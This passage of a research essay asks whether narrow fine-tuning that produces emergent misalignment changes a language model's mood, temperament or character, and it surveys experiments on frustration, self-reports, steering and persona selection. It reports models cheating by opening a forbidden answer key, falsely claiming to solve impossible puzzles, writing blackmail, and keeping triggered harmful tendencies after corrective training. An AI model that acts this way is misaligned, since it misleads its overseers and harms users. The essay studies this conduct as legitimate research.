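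It is less clear why narrow training produces a broad shift, when a model could just learn to give bad advice about cars. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn only the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to their other responses. The general solution that models learn without this penalty fitted the training examples better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to perturbations.

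A solution that is stable in this sense can still be easy to reverse. It can withstand perturbations while the training data stays the same, but training on good examples changes what the model has to learn, so the general solution no longer fits.

### Whether easy reversal counts against temperament

About 120 examples largely undid the effect of 6,000. This ease of reversal is the best evidence in these experiments that the shift is shallower than a change in temperament. If a hostile colleague became pleasant after hearing 120 kind remarks, most people would conclude that the colleague had been in a bad mood. The model likewise seems to have kept most of its earlier character.

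But the colleague only heard remarks, while fine-tuning changed the model's weights. If a user pasted the same 120 examples of good code into a conversation, the model might behave better until the conversation ended, but the next user would get the misaligned model again. Moods respond to ordinary experience, and nothing in ordinary use produces the lasting reversal that Wang and colleagues achieved. Their procedure is closer to a treatment. Therapy can change human traits within months, so a successful treatment does not show that the condition was a mood.

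How quickly a shift can be made or reversed matters if a temperament must, by definition, be deeply rooted. A shift that a developer can install in an afternoon and remove in an hour would not count as a change in temperament, and neither would the calmness that Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma with 280 pairs of replies. If a temperament only has to be stable until someone intervenes, both shifts can count. Traces left by earlier training complicate this further, because removing a behaviour doesn't necessarily remove everything that made it likely.

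### Testing the effect of recent history

Triggers, system prompts and assigned roles are part of the present situation. To test for a mood, a researcher has to give the model the same message after different histories. In a language model, the history is also part of the input, so the researcher should then continue with neutral turns and see whether the history's effect fades.

In experiments on Gemma's frustration, Soligo and colleagues rejected the model's answers in the same way before and after calm training, so their results show a change in how it responds to repeated rejection. When the calmer Gemma had to continue a very frustrated reply, it stayed frustrated less often than before the training but about as often as the raw model, and none of the models tested recovered consistently. The training therefore seems to have reduced Gemma's reactivity much more than the persistence of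 its frustration, but the persistence test covered only the rest of one reply, not the turns that would follow.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues tested the same Gemma model with better controls. They compared conversations in which a user rejected every answer with matched conversations that had the same tasks and number of turns but were not designed to cause frustration. After the user had rejected four answers to ordinary requests, a grading model scored Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in the matched conversations.

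Each conversation ended with the same neutral turn, in which the frustration in Gemma's writing fell almost to zero. But when the researchers gave Gemma a questionnaire about negative feelings, its score was still raised. This could mean that a mood outlasted the emotion, but Gemma still had the rejections in its context when it answered, so it may simply have given the answers that would suit someone with that history.

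Repeated rejection affected Gemma's behaviour as well as its tone. The researchers gave Gemma chances to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Measurements of frustration and desperation in the model's activations predicted misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in its writing did not. This fits the earlier finding that Claude could cheat when steered with the "desperate" vector without sounding desperate.

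They then trained five versions of the model in different ways and had each continue the same conversations, which included the original Gemma's frustrated replies. The table shows how much less often each version misbehaved than the original, in percentage points. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Training | After seven rejections | After neutral replies | Extra effect of rejections |
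|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly narrated solutions, with practice at finding errors | −18.5 | −14.7 | −3.8 |
| Neutrally narrated solutions, with the same practice | −16.3 | −18.3 | +2.0 |
| Calmly narrated solutions only | −11.7 | −14.3 | +2.6 |
| Training in a joyful persona | −29.2 | −16.7 | −12.5 |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 | −20.4 | −18.7 |

If misbehaviour is a rough guide to the model's condition, the middle column shows changes in baseline and the last column shows changes in reactivity. The first three kinds of training changed the baseline but had no clear effect on reactivity. The last two changed both, but also made the model worse at correcting errors. Jhaveri and colleagues made this comparison between training histories only after seeing the results, and each of the last two methods was run only once, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

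This comes closest so far to testing whether fine-tuning changes a model's temperament, but one neutral turn is not enough to show how the model recovers. A fuller experiment would take the original model, the bad-advice model and a good-advice control through the same series of rejections, followed by ten or more neutral turns. At each turn, the researchers would measure emotion vectors just before the reply and ask any questions in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answers didn't affect later turns. A matched conversation without rejections would show how much each model changed just because the conversation got longer.

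Tracking the difference in affect between the fine-tuned model and the original from turn to turn would show which part of the temperament had changed. Suppose the original has a baseline affect of 0, drops to −4 after the rejections, and keeps half of any disturbance from one turn to the next. The table gives the fine-tuned model's affect minus the original's in three invented cases.

| What fine-tuning changed | Before the rejections | 1 turn after | 3 turns after | 10 turns after |
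|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline lowered to −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reactivity raised by half | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Persistence raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

Most studies of narrow fine-tuning test only new conversations, so they would detect only the first case. A test that stopped after the first reply would miss the last case completely.

Repeating the experiment with praise would test whether a more reactive model also responds more strongly to good news. The researchers could delete the rejections from the context halfway through the recovery, to see whether that text had been sustaining the disturbance.

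## Questionnaires about the present moment and about the general pattern

Psychologists often separate passing states from lasting traits by asking people about both. The best-known example is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which Charles Spielberger and his colleagues developed. It has two forms of 20 statements each. The state form asks how a person feels right now, and the trait form asks how they generally feel. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so the total for each form runs from 20 to 80. Someone waiting for a biopsy result might score 65 on the state form and 35 on the trait form.

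Even in people, questionnaires about the present moment overlap a good deal with those about the general pattern. If the two measured mood and temperament separately in language models, a researcher could give both to a model before and after fine-tuning and see which score had changed.

### How well the two forms separate state from trait

*Examining the potential of VR program Tilt Brush in reducing anxiety* describes trait anxiety as a tendency to see situations as threatening and so to become anxious in them. That is close to reactivity, but on the trait form people report how they generally feel. Someone who is always slightly tense may give the same answers as someone who is usually calm but panics when something goes wrong.

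In *Reliability and psychometric properties of the Greek translation*, scores on the state and trait forms correlated at 0.79. When people took the test again, their state scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.96, and their trait scores at 0.98. A measure of passing feelings should change more than that, unless very little happened between the two sessions.

*Do state and trait measures measure states and traits?* (Lance, Christie and Williamson, 2021) analysed answers from 310 people caring for older adults. The state form picked up more passing variation than the trait form, but stable differences between people dominated both. Some of that stability may come from the caregivers' lives, since a person who faces the same strain every day will report much the same feelings each time.

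The trait form isn't specific to anxiety either. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* cites a meta-analysis in which people with depression scored higher on the form than people with anxiety disorders, and it treats the score as a measure of general negative affect.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Lance and his colleagues used latent state-trait theory, which splits a score into three parts:

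$$Y = \xi + \zeta + \varepsilon$$

The latent trait, $\xi$, is the person's average true score across situations. The state residual, $\zeta$, is the amount by which the present occasion raises or lowers the score, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement error. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait for a person as they are at a given time, so the theory allows the trait to change. A language model could therefore have a new latent trait as soon as fine-tuning ends.

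Researchers then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from each part. A test's reliability is the sum of its consistency (the trait's share of the variation) and its occasion-specificity (the state residual's share), as *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* explains.

In this example with invented anxiety scores, Model A is an original model and Model B is a fine-tuned copy. Each takes the test twice on a calm occasion and twice on an upsetting one.

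| | Calm occasion | Upsetting occasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28, 34 | 36, 42 | 35 |
| Model B | 38, 44 | 46, 52 | 45 |

The eight scores have a mean of 40 and a variance of 50. That variance has three sources:

- Each model's average is 5 points from the mean, which contributes 5² = 25.
- On each occasion, a model is 4 points from its own average, which contributes 4² = 16.
- Each score is 3 points from the model's average for that occasion, which contributes 3² = 9.

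The consistency is therefore 25/50 = 0.50, the occasion-specificity is 16/50 = 0.32, and the reliability is 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is error. B scores 10 points higher than A on both occasions, so fine-tuning has raised B's baseline.

Two models with different temperaments can have the same latent trait, because a latent trait is an average level. Suppose that another fine-tuned copy, Model C, averages 31 on the calm occasion and 59 on the upsetting one. Its overall average is 45, so it has the same latent trait as B. But C scores the same as A on the calm occasion, and only its reactivity has changed. The result also depends on which occasions the researcher chose. With two upsetting occasions for every calm one, B's average would be about 46 and C's about 50.

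### What counts as an occasion for a model

When a person retakes a test a week later, it counts as a new occasion because things have happened to them in between. Nothing happens to a model between two empty conversations, so if a researcher repeats the test in a new one, any difference in the answers comes from the random choice of words and belongs in the error term. For a model, an occasion has to be a particular text that comes before the test, such as ten turns of insults or a chat about gardening. Repeating the test after the same text measures the error.

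*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a questionnaire about eating disorders. Across separate conversations, the scores of five of the six models typically varied by only 2–4%, and for 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the answer was the same in all 50 runs. But over nine neutral exchanges within a conversation, scores drifted upward in four of the five models tested. Testing only in new conversations would have made the simulated patients look more stable than they were.

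*Stable Personas* (2026) comes closer to the theory's division. It estimates separately how much models' scores on a questionnaire about attention-deficit symptoms varied between conversations, between turns and for other reasons.

People's writing varies a lot from one occasion to the next. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) measured 26 psychological dimensions in Reddit posts and found that about 73% of the variation was between posts by the same person, although this includes measurement noise. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), the same study found that models told to play a persona did not adjust to such changes in context. A model that answers consistently across situations may therefore be less like a person with a stable temperament than it seems.

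### Anxiety scores after distressing text

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave the state form to a version of GPT-4. Without any other text, it scored 30.8 on average, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. When the researchers placed a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, before each statement, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. The average was 61.6 with an account of a car accident and 77.2 with a military one.

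When the researchers added a relaxation exercise after the traumatic account, the average score was 44.4. The most effective exercise, which GPT-4 had written for chatbots, brought it down to 35.6. Neutral text raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did, so text length doesn't explain the results.

GPT-4's weights were the same throughout, so the difference of 37 points came from the text. In the terms of latent state-trait theory, the occasion had a very large effect. It is less clear that the effect resembles a mood. The model answered each statement in a separate request, with the traumatic account in the context every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect would outlast the account or fade during later conversation. The "recovery" involved only a second text after the first, with no passage of time.

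Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the scores, and they did not give GPT-4 the trait form. Doing so would be an easy and useful check, because a person who has just read something horrible can still report being calm in general. If GPT-4's trait score also rose by 37 points, the model would probably be answering both forms as the story's narrator might.

A person answers the trait form by recalling months of experience, but a model in a new conversation has no earlier conversations to recall. Its answer has to come from its weights, which may hold an accurate description of how it behaves or just a description of how assistants usually talk about themselves.

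### Training compared with prompting

When researchers train a model to have a personality, most of them test it with a questionnaire on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotion, is the trait closest to an emotional baseline.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker was high or low in one of the Big Five traits. To make the dialogues realistic, they used generators trained on Facebook posts by people whose trait scores were known. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on the dialogues and compared them with models that were only instructed to show the trait, without fine-tuning.

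On one questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, the larger model averaged 5.0 for high traits with either instruction or training. For low traits, it averaged 1.6 with the instruction and 1.3 after the more successful kind of training, so training added fairly little for this model. More importantly, the trained models were still given the trait and its level in their prompts during the test. Their scores therefore reflect training and instruction together, and don't show how the models behave by default.

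The smaller model also gave contradictory results. After one kind of training, it scored 3.5 for neuroticism on the first questionnaire when told to be highly neurotic and 1.1 when told to be low in neuroticism. On the second questionnaire, the scores were 3.8 and 3.7, so only the first suggests that the model could become much calmer.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested emotions as well as personality, and didn't rely on questionnaires alone. They asked models to choose their current emotion from a list. They also gave them open-ended tasks, such as recounting a memory or completing an ambiguous situation, because mood affects how people do these things. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched the emotion the researchers were trying to produce.

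| Method | Open-ended answers | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 87.3% | 100% |
| Steering in two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Steering in all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on emotional sentences | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse replies | 57.8% | 34.0% |

Steering in all layers and steering in two layers had almost the same effect on open-ended answers but nearly opposite effects on the multiple-choice question. After fine-tuning on emotional sentences, the model expressed the intended emotion about three quarters of the time but chose it from the list less than half the time. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice question would have missed much of the change.

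For personality, the mismatch was reversed. Fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire, but less well when they had to respond to realistic situations or when a classifier judged their writing style. This is probably because the researchers trained personality with statements that express a trait, which look a lot like questionnaire items, but trained emotion with ordinary sentences in an emotional tone. In both cases, the models did best on the test that most resembled their training.

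### Steadier answers after fine-tuning

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers to a personality test. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, asked whether fine-tuning reduces this problem. They trained models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles, then gave the models a questionnaire with numbers, words or letters as answers. The variability of the answers fell by roughly 15% to 33%, for example from 1.80 to 1.23 for GPT-3.5 with numbered answers.

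The steadier answers were not more accurate. Rajput and colleagues classed each trait as high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles, and told the models which profile to adopt. Gemma-7B matched the most profiles, 3 of the 32, before any fine-tuning, but only 1 or 2 afterwards. Guessing would match 1 on average.

Matching a whole profile is hard. A model that got each of the five traits right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of the time, or between 2 and 3 profiles out of 32. The models may therefore have had some success on single traits, but the results are not evidence that they acquired the essay writers' personalities.

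The lower variability may also partly reflect a weakness in the trained models. The researchers calculated it across all 32 assigned profiles, so it would fall if the models distinguished less between them. For example, a model that chose the middle option for every statement would show no variability, but it would also have no measurable personality.

The same caution applies to affect. Developers could train a model to answer "calm" to every question about its feelings. It would then get the same low anxiety score after a compliment, an insult or a traumatic story, however the questions were worded. But its frustration with impossible puzzles might be just as strong as before the training.

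### Whether misaligned models describe themselves accurately

Misaligned models are a good test of self-description because researchers can compare it with behaviour that has clearly changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that these models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did. Their ratings went back down after further training realigned them. The researchers had not shown the models examples of their own bad behaviour before asking.

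Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting version 350 questions, ten times each. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

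| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Another test gave a similar split. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

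The models trained on code, security and legal advice did report some misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their own at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The choice between two descriptions was too crude to detect this smaller change.

Even the accurate self-descriptions may not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can say it is malicious because the character would say so. In a preliminary analysis, the direction in the activations that tracked harmful behaviour was almost perpendicular to the one that tracked self-assessment, so training could change one without the other. They also trained models to claim to be conscious before training them on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their behaviour was hardly more harmful.

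A fine-tuned model that describes itself as irritable may be irritable, or it may have learned to describe an irritable character. A model may also be irritable even if it describes itself as even-tempered.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

The broad wording of personality tests may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model meant to turn over cards in a gambling game. The study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

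When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and attitudes predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with best correlations of about 0.06 to 0.07 on those three tasks, compared with up to about 0.20 in people.

However, a model that has just written that it will be careful can read this when it does the task, so the researchers repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The link between self-report and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy, which depended heavily on the immediate prompt, but remained for implicit bias, which was nearly the same in every conversation. Giving the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour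 match those reports.

These correlations come from runs of a single model under slightly different settings. A questionnaire could fail to predict the small differences between those runs and still detect a large one between an original model and its fine-tuned copy. Weckauff and colleagues' results give more direct but mixed evidence on whether questionnaires detect the effects of fine-tuning.

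### Ratings compared with activations

It is hard to say which behaviour should match a self-report of affect, so some researchers compare these self-reports with activations instead. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) extracted directions for four states, including happy versus sad, from eight models. During 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, they asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9 after every reply, putting each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

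Over the ten turns, the models' happiness ratings tended to rise while the activations moved toward sadness. Across the four states, the activations before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, even where the two were clearly related. Activations at the start of the answer explained 13.6% in comparable cases. The question itself had typically moved the activations by about three standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply, and a question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far.

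Steering a model toward a state usually raised its rating for that state, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But a rating was more closely related to the state it was meant to measure than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. For example, a model's happiness rating might depend more on its interest than on its happiness. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better.

Asking the question in a separate copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the rest of the original, but the answer still comes from a model that is already responding to the question. A researcher who wants to find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's affective baseline would do better to record the activations before asking it anything.

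## Arguments for calling the shift a mood, a temperament or something else

A fine-tuned model's answers about itself are not enough to show whether its mood or its temperament has changed. Most published opinions rely instead on comparisons with familiar things, such as a brain, a genome or an actor. These comparisons concern different parts of the system, which explains much of the disagreement.

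### The case for mood

Anthropic loosely compares persona vectors to brain areas whose activity changes with a person's mood or attitude. The comparison is reasonable because a persona vector affects replies on many subjects, as a mood does, and its activity rises and falls during a conversation.

But the comparison is about activations, and a single reading of them cannot show whether a state is passing or lasting. Anthropic does not use the comparison to settle the question either, since it describes the vectors on the same page as controlling "character traits".

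A more specific argument for mood would start from how moods affect thinking. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, lists four effects that researchers have found in people and other animals. Unpleasant moods tend to draw attention to negative things, bring back unhappy memories, make ambiguous situations look worse and make losses matter more. Researchers test for the effect on ambiguous situations by teaching an animal to approach one cue for a reward and avoid another that leads to punishment, then showing it a cue in between. Animals in a bad state more often treat the in-between cue as a warning.

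Williams examined three prominent studies of emotion-like states in language models and found that none had tested for any of these effects. The animal test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could show the original GPT-4o and the car-advice version the same note from a manager, such as "Come and see me tomorrow", and ask what it probably means. If the fine-tuned model expected trouble more often than the original, the shift would affect its interpretation, as a mood does. If it read the note as the original did but then suggested blackmailing the manager, the shift would affect its recommendations.

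The test should cover more than one unpleasant emotion, because fear makes people's judgements more pessimistic and anger makes them more optimistic. The test also wouldn't separate mood from temperament, since a habitually anxious employee expects trouble too.

Some models already have something closer to a mood in their activations. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mazes where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The activations for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions, and activity along this line also tracked success and failure on mathematics problems. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the penalty end, it became less confident, more negative in tone, and more likely to refuse requests and doubt its reasoning. The same push affected models that had not been trained on the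 mazes, so the line seems to have existed before the training.

This resembles Lazarus's view that a mood is an evaluation of how life is going overall. Williams objects that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of a losing position without feeling bad. Even if the line corresponds to a mood, it changes with each success and failure, while the car-advice model's altered weights do not.

### The case for temperament

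One informal proposal compares a model's weights to a genome. Identical twins share their DNA but develop different personalities, and agents running on the same weights can likewise behave differently after long, separate histories. On this view, a model has a temperament, which makes some personalities more likely than others, but no personality of its own. Moving the model along the evil persona vector would make harmful personalities more likely, perhaps only in certain situations, just as one of two generally decent twins may still cheat at poker.

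The proposal treats a personality as a stable pattern of movement between states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is either cooperative or hostile on each turn. If it is cooperative, it becomes hostile on the next turn with probability $p$, and if it is hostile, it becomes cooperative with probability $q$. In the long run, it is hostile for this share of turns:

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.18$, the share is 10%. If fine-tuning raises $p$ to 0.06, the share becomes 25%. A test that starts with a cooperative agent and measures only its next turn would show a rise from 2% to 6%. Short tests may therefore understate how much a shift matters for an agent that runs for weeks.

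Unlike a genome, a model's weights contain vocabulary and opinions before a conversation begins, which weakens the comparison. The car-advice model recommends robbing a bank in its first reply, when no personality has had time to develop.

In *MTI* (Model Temperament Index, a set of behavioural tests), Jeong (2026) also argues for "temperament", but for different reasons. Jeong prefers the term to "personality" because training fixes a model's tendencies before anyone uses it, and because the weights and architecture are analogous to a biological constitution. In one test, the user disputes the model's opinion for five turns, starting with polite disagreement and ending with doubts about the model's competence. The ten small models tested gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

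These differences in behaviour are large and can be measured without self-reports. But being fixed in the weights doesn't make something a temperament, because a model's knowledge that Paris is in France is fixed there too. A model might also give in because it is unsure of its opinion or because its training rewarded deference.

*AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament* argues from Claude's emotion vectors that post-training shapes a temperament, meaning the way Claude tends to respond under pressure. The essay rejects the word "mood" because these vectors help produce the next few words and do not hold a steady level throughout a conversation. As evidence that the vectors matter, it cites an experiment on Claude's preferences between activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, and steering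 with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity previously chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

The essay is right that people who panic make different decisions from people who stay calm. But it also counts truthfulness and flattery as matters of temperament, and a calm person can be a skilled liar. Its best evidence, the shift towards brooding and away from exuberance, comes from post-training as a whole, so it doesn't establish that a narrow fine-tune has a similar effect.

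### The case for a change of character

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and helped discover emergent misalignment, gave a different explanation in a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Like Wang and colleagues, he thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the same idea. It predicts that training on a reply to a message will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would write that reply to that message.

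One can picture this as weighing hypotheses about who the assistant is:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{replies}) \propto P(\text{character})\prod_i P(\text{reply}_i\mid\text{character})$$

Here are some invented numbers for a model that learns from three examples of insecure code that the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing such code | Probability after three examples |
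|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and helpful | 98.9% | 5% | 8% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 50% | 83% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 50% | 8% |

The two malicious characters would write the insecure code equally often, so further examples would not change the ten-to-one ratio between their probabilities. Evans thinks the narrow character starts out less likely because hardly anyone in the original training text sabotages code but otherwise behaves well. If the user has asked for insecure code, all three characters would write it about equally often, so their probabilities would hardly change. That would explain why the educational version of the insecure-code data did not make models broadly harmful. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and Evans acknowledges that neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

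His group's most vivid example used 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, which together fit Adolf Hitler. After training on them, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data. Neither "mood" nor "temperament" describes this change very well, because it resembles an actor switching roles from Horatio to Iago, which doesn't make the actor more irritable.

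A model can keep its name and still become malicious or dishonest, which in Cloninger's terms is a change of character. A dishonest person can be cheerful or gloomy, and could become honest without becoming more or less cheerful.

But a character has a temperament as well as values. If a developer trained a model on short-tempered replies, the model might adopt a short-tempered character by the same process. The theory explains how a narrow dataset can produce a broad change, but it doesn't predict which of the character's traits will change.

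Inference about characters also can't explain every side effect of training. Evans describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out references associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls, most strongly when both models came from the same base model. Nobody could infer a preference for owls from those numbers, and similar effects occur in tiny neural networks that have no characters.

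"Playing a role" may also understate how deep the change goes, since an actor normally keeps his own beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* distinguishes shallow roles from deeper personas. A helpful assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model with a deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. A model that convincingly plays a historical role also keeps its internal representations of what is true largely intact, while emergent misalignment changes them more broadly.

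### Whether frozen weights can have a temperament

One objection to the temperament label is that a deployed model's weights do not change in response to events, so a shift stored in them would last whether it was a mood, a temperament or something else. If a man stays irritable through a wedding, a promotion and a long holiday, his irritability has lasted through events that might have changed it. The car-advice model's tendency, however, returns in each conversation because the operator loads the same file.

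*Where is the Mind?* describes a case from the television series *Pantheon*. Captors upload the mind of an engineer named Chanda, run several copies at once and erase their memories at the end of each day. Suppose they had scanned him on a morning when he had slept badly and was in a bad mood. Every copy would start every day in that mood. Someone who spoke to the copies only at nine in the morning would think Chanda was ill-tempered, even though the copies' mood lifted by lunchtime.

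Most tests of fine-tuned models cover only the start of a conversation, so they can't show whether the shift fades. If it faded over fifty ordinary turns and came back in the next conversation, it would be more like a preserved mood. If it stayed at the same level through fifty turns on varied subjects, it would be more like a temperament.

Either result is possible, because a model's behavior can change with events in its context even when its weights are frozen. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that language models' personality scores are stable under neutral conditions but shift when researchers add life events. Divorce and unemployment strongly disrupted some models' scores. A fine-tuned tendency could likewise weaken as the context changes.

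On some theories, the fact that the weights are frozen is also a reason not to call the shift a mood. Williams treats pleasant and unpleasant states as events that occur at a particular time. The pain of a stubbed toe, for example, starts sharply and fades, unlike the lasting belief that stubbing a toe hurts. By that standard, nothing in the weights can itself be a mood, though changed weights could make such states more frequent. Theories that treat moods as dispositions or biases, such as Sizer's, do not rule out a mood in the weights on these grounds.

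### Reactivity and early origin

Another objection is that temperament includes how strongly someone reacts and how well they recover, so a change of baseline is only part of it. Jeong measures reactivity but defines it differently from Rothbart, as how much a model's output varies when the wording, setting or framing of the same task changes. A model could score higher because it writes longer replies in a hospital setting than in a boardroom, without any difference in affect.

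Jeong compared one pair of models, the raw and assistant versions of Llama 3.1, and found that assistant training changed the model's reactivity, compliance and resilience under stress. Its sociality, the effort it spontaneously devotes to relationships, stayed about the same. Jeong also reports that these four dimensions are largely independent, because no correlation between them reached 0.42 across nine assistant models. But with only nine models, an observed correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.85.

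The warm models and the calmer Gemma provide better evidence that fine-tuning can change emotional reactivity. Self-regulation has received less attention, but *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament* describes a possible example in Claude. When one speaker's emotions are intense, Claude's representation of the other speaker's emotions tends to become calmer, and vice versa. The researchers who found this warn that it may partly be an artefact of the training data. If it is real, a fine-tune that weakened it would make the model less steady with a panicking user, even if its average tone stayed the same.

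Training can make a model sound calm without improving its self-regulation. The same essay describes "emotion deflection" vectors, which correspond to not expressing an emotion such as anger. One is active when Claude writes a calm, professional blackmail email. Rewarding calm wording might strengthen these vectors and leave the underlying reaction unchanged.

Another objection to calling the shift a change in temperament is that temperament appears early and is largely unlearned, whereas a model learns everything in its weights. Someone could reply that pretraining plays the part of inheritance. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of assistants. Alignment training rearranged the representations but did not create them. Even if these representations form early, a narrow fine-tune still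 adjusts them after pretraining.

A late change can still be a change of temperament. *Where is the Mind?* discusses Phineas Gage, a railway worker who was mild-mannered and responsible until an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe. Afterwards he was impulsive and irreverent. If Gage's temperament changed, then temperaments usually arise early but don't have to.

Temperament is also supposed to be deep-rooted, and Evans told Qureshi that a harmful shift can remain even when a small amount of further training seems to have removed it. In his experiments, corrective training or a large share of good data made models look almost entirely aligned, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training.

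In one such case, the training recipes were harmless except for those with fish or seafood, which also included something poisonous. The resulting model gave sensible advice when a user asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Corrective training may therefore confine a shift to fewer situations without removing it. The remaining tendency would be more persistent than it looked, but also less general, and so less like a temperament.

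### A model that keeps learning

The frozen-weights objection depends on how companies currently run their models. A developer could instead update the weights slightly after every conversation. Suppose that $h_t$ is how far the weights have moved towards hostility, $g_t$ is the effect of the latest conversation, and

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + g_t$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the fraction of the earlier shift that remains after each update. A developer could keep $\lambda$ below 1 by moving the weights partway back to their original values each time.

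For example, suppose ten insulting conversations each add 1 to hostility, and twenty ordinary conversations after them add nothing. With $\lambda = 0.9$, hostility rises to 6.5 and then falls to 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, it rises to 10 and stays there.

In the first case, the shift follows recent events, affects many subjects and fades, so it behaves like a mood even though the model stores it in its weights. In the second case, every insult has a permanent effect. The model's temperament would consist of its original weights, the value of $\lambda$ and how much a given insult adds. Mood and temperament differ here in how the change behaves over time, and either can be stored in the weights.

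Such a model could also have an emotional condition in Haybron's sense, if the updates responded to how things were going for it. But the updates might respond to something else. For example, if the developer rewarded whatever users rated highly, a week of good ratings could make the model more flattering, regardless of how many of its tasks had failed. Williams notes that in reinforcement learning the reward is external to the model and changes the weights directly, so the model doesn't need to represent the reward. The model in the maze experiment did represent good and bad outcomes, but Williams finds no evidence that it used those representations to learn. On theories that require a mood to come from an evaluation of events, a fading shift in the weights would not be enough to count as a mood.

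It would also be odd for one user's insults to make the model curt with everyone else the next day. People who leave a bad meeting sometimes snap at a colleague who wasn't there, but they were in the meeting themselves. The model in the new conversation has no record of the insults, and it is unclear whether the same individual was present on both occasions.

### Who or what has the disposition

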